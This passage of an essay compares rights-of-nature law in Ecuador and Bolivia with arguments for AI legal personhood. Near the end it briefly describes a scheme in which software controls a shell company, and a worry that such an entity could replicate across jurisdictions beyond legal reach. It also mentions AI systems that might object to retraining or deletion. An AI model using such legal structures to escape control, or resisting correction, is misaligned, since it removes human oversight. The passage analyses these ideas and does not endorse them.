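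An animal's rights depend on its species, so only a migratory animal, for example, has a right to its migration route. These rights also depend on ecology, so a jaguar doesn't violate the rights of its prey, people may eat meat, and the state may kill invasive animals to protect an ecosystem. Serra-Palao (2025), in *Naturaleza, animales, derechos*, criticises the incoherences that come from placing animal rights inside the rights of nature. For example, on the court's reasoning, an invasive goat has rights of its own, but the state may kill it because the surrounding ecosystem would be better off without it.

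The court limited sentience in the strict sense to beings with a central nervous system, but it didn't make sentience a condition for having rights. Those rights rest on the intrinsic value of nature and its parts, so a river can have them even though it feels nothing.

The case also exposed a weakness of open standing. Burbano sued for Estrellita's freedom but wanted to take her back to a house that the court considered another form of captivity. The judges replied that a wild animal's rights must be protected objectively, whatever the person suing wants.

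The court ordered the human-rights ombudsman to draft an animal-rights law within six months and the National Assembly to pass it within two years (Lostal, 2024, *One step forward, two steps back*). The ombudsman's office produced a bill, but the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such laws and cases, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in April 2026.

### How often nature wins

Kauffman and Martin read the rulings in all 55 lawsuits, which they drew from a worldwide dataset they had compiled. Half of the suits date from 2019 to February 2022, and the share of decisions in nature's favour rose after 2018. The count covers only disputes in which somebody raised the rights of nature, so it can't show what fraction of environmental harm reaches a judge.

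Morales Naranjo covers fewer cases, all from the Constitutional Court, but continues to February 2025. From 2008 to 2018 the court rejected all ten suits that defenders of nature brought. It upheld nature's rights in four other cases, two of them brought by government bodies. In one of those two, the environment ministry sought to remove a shrimp farm from a protected mangrove. Morales Naranjo calls this rights of nature "à la carte". From 2019 to early 2022 the court decided ten cases in nature's favour, but over the next three years it issued only three decisions on the subject.

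These figures don't give a success rate. For 2019 to 2022 the study lists the favourable rulings but not the number of failed claims, and two of the ten rulings concerned requests for local referendums on mining. The court also chooses many of its cases for their value as precedents, so they aren't typical of what happens before a local judge.

### Yasuní and the attempt to replace the constitution

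President Rafael Correa's government offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid about half of what it would have earned from the oil. Too little money came in, and Correa dropped the offer in August 2013. A collective called YASunidos then spent ten years trying to get a referendum on whether to leave the oil in the ground. On 20 August 2023, 58.95 per cent of voters chose to leave it there.

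The Constitutional Court had set a one-year deadline for ending production. Petroecuador, the state oil company, asked for three more years, and the court refused. By February 2025, about six months after the deadline, only one of the field's 247 wells had closed, according to Morales Naranjo.

The court treated the Yasuní case mainly as one about political participation, so it isn't a clean test of nature's rights. If anything, that makes the result more discouraging, because the campaigners had the constitution, the highest court and a national majority behind them, and oil production still continued. Stopping an operating oil field costs a government far more than cancelling exploration in a cloud forest.

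Victims of oil pollution have also waited. After pipelines broke near the San Rafael waterfall and spilled about 15,000 barrels of oil, the court, as composed from 2019 to 2022, selected the case to develop the law. In August 2022, after the court's membership had changed, two of its judges shelved the case, partly because they said there was already plenty of case law. A ruling in November 2024 annulled the lower courts' decisions but ordered no repairs.

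President Daniel Noboa then asked voters to convene an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have dropped or weakened the rights of nature. On 16 November 2025 more than 60 per cent voted to keep the 2008 text, as the Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights' *Ecuador Constitutional Court* (2026) reports. The question covered the whole constitution, so the result wasn't a vote on the rights of nature in particular.

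The court's first rights-of-nature ruling after the referendum was strange because the polluter won, although the land does benefit from the clean-up. In 2020 a Petroecuador oil field contaminated 650 square metres of land, some of it private. The landowner refused to let the company in to clean up before the damage was assessed, for fear of losing evidence for a compensation claim. The court sided with Petroecuador because delay was making the damage worse, and confirmed that public bodies can sue to protect nature. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Court* dates the ruling to 11 December 2025, while the Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision, dates it to February 2026.

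### Why Ecuador's courts did more

The constitutional rank of nature's rights, open standing to sue, an active Constitutional Court and organised litigants could each explain why Ecuador has fuller case law than Bolivia. Comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of these factors, but Ecuador's own history helps, because court results changed while the constitutional text stayed the same.

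Defenders of nature were losing in court in 2012 but winning in 2021, after the constitutional judges had been replaced. The constitutional rank of nature's rights and the rules on who could sue to protect them were the same in both years. In August 2018 a transitional council dismissed all nine judges, citing a lack of independence from the executive, and a new court took office in early 2019. Two of its members, Ramiro Ávila and Agustín Grijalva, had already researched the rights of nature. Ávila had also served as a "prosecutor for the Earth" at a citizens' tribunal in 2014, so a mining company might reasonably have doubted his impartiality. Both judges left in February 2022, after which the court rarely ruled on the subject.

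The later decline may be less serious than it looks, since lower courts can apply the existing precedents. Hale reports, for example, that in October 2023 a judge recognised the rights of the Alambí river and annulled a hydroelectric project's permission to use its water.

Organised litigants were clearly necessary, but they had been involved from the start and had lost ten times. Kauffman and Martin found that the early defeats discouraged civil-society groups from suing, and that suits surged once the new court was in place. So the judges seem to have influenced the litigants at least as much as the reverse.

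Open standing looks like the weakest explanation for the gap between Ecuador and Bolivia, since an opposition deputy and a park ranger could bring the jaguar case in Bolivia. Constitutional rank matters more, because it lets judges overturn statutes as well as permits. But Bolivia's courts became bolder in 2025 without any change to the Mother Earth laws, which again suggests that much depends on who the judges are. Three new judges joined Ecuador's Constitutional Court in March 2025. They inherited a case about mining in the Nangaritza forest, which the court selected in March 2020 and had not decided six years later.

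## How the precedent is used in arguments about AI

Some writers on AI have drawn an argument from laws like Bolivia's and Ecuador's. It runs as follows:

1. Some legal systems give rights to entities that are not human, cannot speak and are not individual minds.
2. So humanity, speech and an individual mind are not preconditions for holding legal rights.
3. So the nature of an AI system does not rule it out as a holder of rights.

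Bolivia's Mother Earth laws show that a legislature could give rights to an AI system, as it could to any object, but they give no reason to do so. Bolivia passed them because people were damaging rivers and forests. Advocates of AI personhood need a different reason, for example that the system can suffer, or that people it harms need someone to sue. The laws are also a precedent only in a loose sense, since a Bolivian statute binds nobody outside Bolivia.

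Company law had already established that a legal person needn't be human or have a mind of its own. But a company's rights mostly serve the people who own and run it. Under rights of nature, the law protects something for its own benefit, even though it makes no decisions. This helps the case for AI only if an AI system has a good of its own to protect, and no statute can settle that question about moral standing.

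### Gellers's robots

Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, gives the argument a book-length treatment. He asks when some robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights, and separates four kinds of personhood that people tend to run together:

| Kind of personhood | What bears on it |
|---|---|
| Psychological | Consciousness, intentionality, sentience |
| Moral | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility, will |
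| Legal | Capacity to hold rights and burdens; practical reasons for granting the status |
| Relational | The entity's social and ecological setting, its material and its appearance |

Each factor comes in degrees, and none has a minimum threshold. The row on legal personhood is the useful part because it lets a court consider a robot's legal status without first deciding whether the robot is conscious.

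Rights of nature are cited as evidence that courts already grant legal personhood to non-humans. Gellers examines four rulings: the Vilcabamba case in Ecuador, one on the Atrato river in Colombia, and two from the Uttarakhand High Court in India, on the Ganges and Yamuna rivers and on Himalayan glaciers. The Indian rulings support his argument most. The judges relied on older cases that treated Hindu idols as legal persons, and reasoned that society's needs could justify extending the status to "any entity", including objects. If that reasoning holds, a robot could qualify. But India's Supreme Court suspended the Ganges ruling within months, which makes it a weak precedent.

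He concedes that the Latin American rulings help less. He finds little room in the Vilcabamba decision for anything beyond natural entities. He thinks the Colombian court's respect for Indigenous worldviews might leave room for culturally important things made of any material, but the court didn't make that point.

He uses a philosophical argument to extend the case from rivers to robots. He argues that humans have altered the planet so thoroughly that the distinction between natural and artificial is now meaningless, so robots are part of the environment too. This is the weakest step in the book, because someone can accept that people have affected every river and still see important differences between a river and a robot dog.

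In one of Gellers's two test cases, an elderly woman with failing sight lives alone with a robot dog called Fi-Do. A burglar takes its charging station, and Fi-Do runs out of power. The question is whether the burglar has violated Fi-Do's rights. Gellers suggests that legal personhood might be justified if a claim in Fi-Do's name would deter burglars or encourage people to treat robots and live animals more humanely. In the other case, a person strikes a humanoid sex robot, Pat, on the subway, in front of passengers who think Pat is human. The practical reason for granting personhood there might be to strengthen norms against domestic violence.

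He reaches no verdict on either robot, and candidly describes his tools as "menus, not quadratic equations". Without thresholds or weights, the framework gives judges little guidance, and two judges could both apply it faithfully and disagree about Fi-Do. His practical reasons also all concern benefits to people and animals. Ordinary criminal law already punishes the burglar for stealing the woman's property, and a heavier sentence might deter theft just as well.

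### What Bolivia contributes

This literature barely mentions Bolivia. The main text of Gellers's book mentions it only in passing, in a sentence about how Indigenous ideas of living well influenced Ecuador's constitution and Bolivia's statutes. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018), a paper against AI personhood, lists trees and rivers among the things for which people have sought personhood, but doesn't discuss Bolivia. This neglect is understandable, since Ecuador has the case law, New Zealand has named guardians, and the Indian judges wrote the most sweeping reasoning.

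The text of Bolivia's *Law of the Rights of Mother Earth* suggests that it does not cover AI systems. Article 5 gives rights to all of Mother Earth's components, and on Gellers's view of nature a robot might count as one. But the law's right to the diversity of life protects beings from artificial modification that threatens their existence or functioning, so the list of rights mentions technology only as a danger. The 2010 draft Declaration's definition of "being" also leaves out manufactured things, and its closing clause allows further rights only for beings as defined.

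Even a successful claim under the Mother Earth laws would give a chatbot rights it has no use for, such as those to water, clean air and the restoration of damaged life systems.

### Is the river really the person?

New Zealand's law is a more promising model because it provides for someone to act for the rights holder. In 2017 an act of parliament made Te Awa Tupua a legal person. Te Awa Tupua is the Whanganui River, understood as a living whole from the mountains to the sea. Two people act in its name, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

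Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, divide legal persons into two kinds. "Fictional" persons, such as companies, are arrangements that the law creates among existing people and can dissolve. "Non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, exist whatever the law does, and the law only recognises them. On this account, the legal person on the Whanganui River is fictional. It is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the physical river remains an object.

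If a legislature copied the model for an AI system, it would create a new legal person, similar to a subsidiary with a board, but the AI itself would remain an object with no control over that person. This arrangement suits a river, which makes no claims of its own, but not an AI system that people wanted to free, marry or name in a will. Alexander and colleagues expect those demands to strain the law. The rights would also be the wrong kind, because a legislature can withdraw a company's rights when policy changes but is not supposed to be able to withdraw freedom from slavery.

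They add that the river cases depend on a people's long relationship with a place. The Whanganui River had custodians before a statute made it a legal person, while a new AI system has no such custodians.

The best reply to the claim about objects is that needing a representative doesn't make the representative the rights holder. A baby can't instruct a lawyer either, but its rights don't belong to its parents. The New Zealand act also gives personhood to the river, not to the two people who speak for it.

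Bolivia is most useful in this debate as a test of Alexander and colleagues' argument, which they base on New Zealand. They hold that creating a non-human legal person always involves special roles for specific people. But neither Bolivia nor Ecuador has a working guardian for nature, so no organisation there could be the "real" legal person. Either nature itself holds the rights, or nobody does and the laws only impose duties on people. Alexander and colleagues also write that the law everywhere treats animals as objects, but this overlooks the Estrellita ruling of 2022.

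The point about custodians is also weaker than it looks. Courts need no ancient tradition to appoint guardians for orphans or for adults who can't manage their affairs. Tradition supplies knowledge of what is good for the river, and it's hard to say who would know what is good for an AI.

Alexander and colleagues think current AI systems should remain legal objects, but that some future, much more humanlike systems might merit recognition as non-fictional persons, through something like the registration that gives a newborn a legal identity. They base this on the coherence of the law and don't assume that any AI will be sentient. If they are right, the law on rivers is the wrong starting point for advocates of AI personhood.

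### Interests, minds and wholes

The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki raises a more basic doubt in *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022). On one common theory, a right protects an interest of its holder. It's far from obvious that a river has interests, rather than just a condition that fish and farmers prefer. A law meant to give a river rights may therefore do something else, such as put duties on people or create a body to look after the water. In that case, step 1 of the argument from precedent fails.

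A defender can answer with Stone's test, which depends only on how courts decide who can sue, whose injury counts and who gets the benefit. A river can pass that test without having interests in any deeper sense, but so can almost anything a legislature chooses, including a toaster. Anyone who wants a stricter meaning of "right" has to settle first whether an AI system has interests, and a comparison with rivers doesn't help answer that question.

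Sentience is a further difference between the Bolivian precedent and the case for AI personhood. Most people who think an AI might matter morally have in mind an individual that could feel pain or want things. Bolivia's laws give rights to Mother Earth as a whole, and those rights don't depend on what any part of it feels. A forest can be healthy while animals in it starve, so a country could fully honour the rights of nature without taking a view on whether an individual's suffering matters. Ecuador's monkey case is a closer parallel, but the court tied the monkey's rights to the ecology of her species, and an AI system has no natural habitat.

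Some environmental philosophers argue for moral standing without relying on sentience. Paul Taylor, whose work Gellers discusses, held that every living thing pursues a good of its own, whether or not it can feel. He excluded machines because people program their goals. Stone answered in 1987 that as programs grow more complex, their outputs become harder to foresee from what any programmer intended. He was right about the programs, but unpredictability doesn't give a system a good of its own. The weather is also unpredictable, and it has no such good. A better reply would need to show that a system has aims its makers didn't give it, and that pursuing them can go well or badly for the system itself.

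### Does the comparison persuade people?

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, tested the argument on the public. They asked 1,270 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, how far they agreed with giving AI programs or robots eleven rights, including the rights to own assets and to life. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read one of four randomly assigned sets of cards, for about a minute and a half on average, and answered again.

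| What the cards explained | Participants | Effect size (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human entities already hold rights | 306 | 0.440 |
| The law doesn't require humanity | 296 | 0.278 |
| Scholars disagree about the requirements | 286 | 0.143 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights | 382 | 0.127 |

The non-human examples shifted the average answer by 0.41 points on the four-point range. Hedges' g, which divides that shift by the spread of the answers, was 0.44, a small to moderate effect.

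Across the whole sample, no right went from average disagreement to average agreement. Only protection from cruel treatment had average support at the start, at 0.17, and the cards hardly changed that score. Of the others, the right to copyright came closest to average agreement, reaching −0.03 among people who read the non-human examples.

The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of nature's rights. The non-human cards included the Whanganui River, but they also explained that companies can sue and sign contracts. The rights to sue and to sign contracts were among those on which opinion moved most, by nearly 0.6 points each, so the river example may have had very little effect.

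The paper also doesn't describe a control group that answered twice but read nothing, or read something irrelevant. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Lima and colleagues think this is unlikely because the shifts were consistently positive, but participants trying to please the researchers would produce the same pattern. The comparison between sets of cards is better evidence. People who read about non-human rights holders moved 0.28 points further than people who read about women, slaves and children, and both groups had the same chance to guess the purpose.

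A second sample of 164 people, matched to the US population by age, gender and region, ranked the rights in a similar order. This supports the finding about which rights people dislike most, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of the cards. The answers also predate ChatGPT, when few respondents had had a long conversation with a machine, and opinion may have changed since for reasons unrelated to the legal status of rivers.

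### Laws that shut out lakes and AI together

Legislators who oppose legal personhood for nature and AI have also linked the two. In 2022 Idaho passed a law that denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with House Bill 249, which forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather or astronomical objects.

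Laws that forbid non-human personhood indirectly support the argument from precedent, because a legislature has no need to forbid what the law could never do. They also count against the idea that each new rights holder makes the next more likely, since an example can alarm people as well as inspire them.

The lists are a crude judgment about AI, though, because people oppose personhood for a lake mostly to protect farms, towns and mines that want the water, and oppose it for AI mostly to keep companies from escaping liability and people from losing power to machines. Both states also exclude animals, many of which plainly can suffer, so evidence that an AI was sentient would not be enough to exempt it from either law. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, treats AI separately from nature. It would bar AI systems from personhood and also declare them nonsentient, an attempt to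 settle by statute a question that belongs to science and philosophy.

The bans may also miss the most likely way for AI to exercise legal rights. Yampolskiy describes a scheme by the law professor Shawn Bayern in which someone sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will follow a piece of software's output, and then resigns as its only member. If the scheme works, the software in effect exercises the company's rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI, but the legal person here is the company, so neither ban obviously applies. Yampolskiy worried that such a company could copy itself across jurisdictions and that no court could imprison it. He thought explicit bans on AI personhood desirable but unlikely to pass, though Idaho passed one within four years. His main fear concerns company law and has nothing to do with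 rights of nature.

### Who would speak for an AI?

An AI system that had rights but could not act for itself in court would need a guardian, and the obvious candidate is the company that built it. Alexander and colleagues note that AI companies might control legal persons set up around their own systems. They suspect that an advanced AI would prefer its own rights to rights held by a corporation that controls it, even one acting as a steward. The Bolivian case suggests a reason for this preference, although this is an inference and they do not make the comparison.

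The Bolivian state must both defend Mother Earth and promote mining, but it earns money only from mining. When the two duties conflicted, ministries tended to side with the mines. A developer that both owned an AI system and spoke for it would face the same conflict more directly. It would have to say whether the system objected to more work, retraining or deletion, when reporting an objection would cost it money. It might also use the system's rights for its own benefit, for instance by citing a right to privacy to keep inspectors out.

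An AI would be worse off than a river in one respect, because outsiders would find it harder to check how it is treated. A park ranger or an Indigenous organisation can challenge the state's account by testing a river for mercury or photographing a mining raft, but much of the evidence about an AI system is on its developer's computers. Unlike a river, the system can talk, but the developer has trained it and can change what it tends to say. Its testimony in favour of its owner would therefore be weak evidence, and its complaints might disappear in the next version.

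Deals with an AI depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. In an early pilot cited by Alexander and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude incentives and then donated money to a charity of its "choosing". Claude could not hold the money or enforce the promise, so it had to rely on the people who made the deal to keep it. Letting an AI own assets would fix part of that problem, but not if the developer also controlled the account.

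New Zealand's arrangement is a better starting point than Bolivia's because the state picks only one of the river's two representatives. An AI equivalent might pair the developer's nominee with someone the developer can't appoint, pay or dismiss, and give that person access to the system's training records. Ecuador lets anyone sue, which would stop the developer from being the AI's only representative but would also let people with their own plans for the AI bring cases, as in Estrellita's case.
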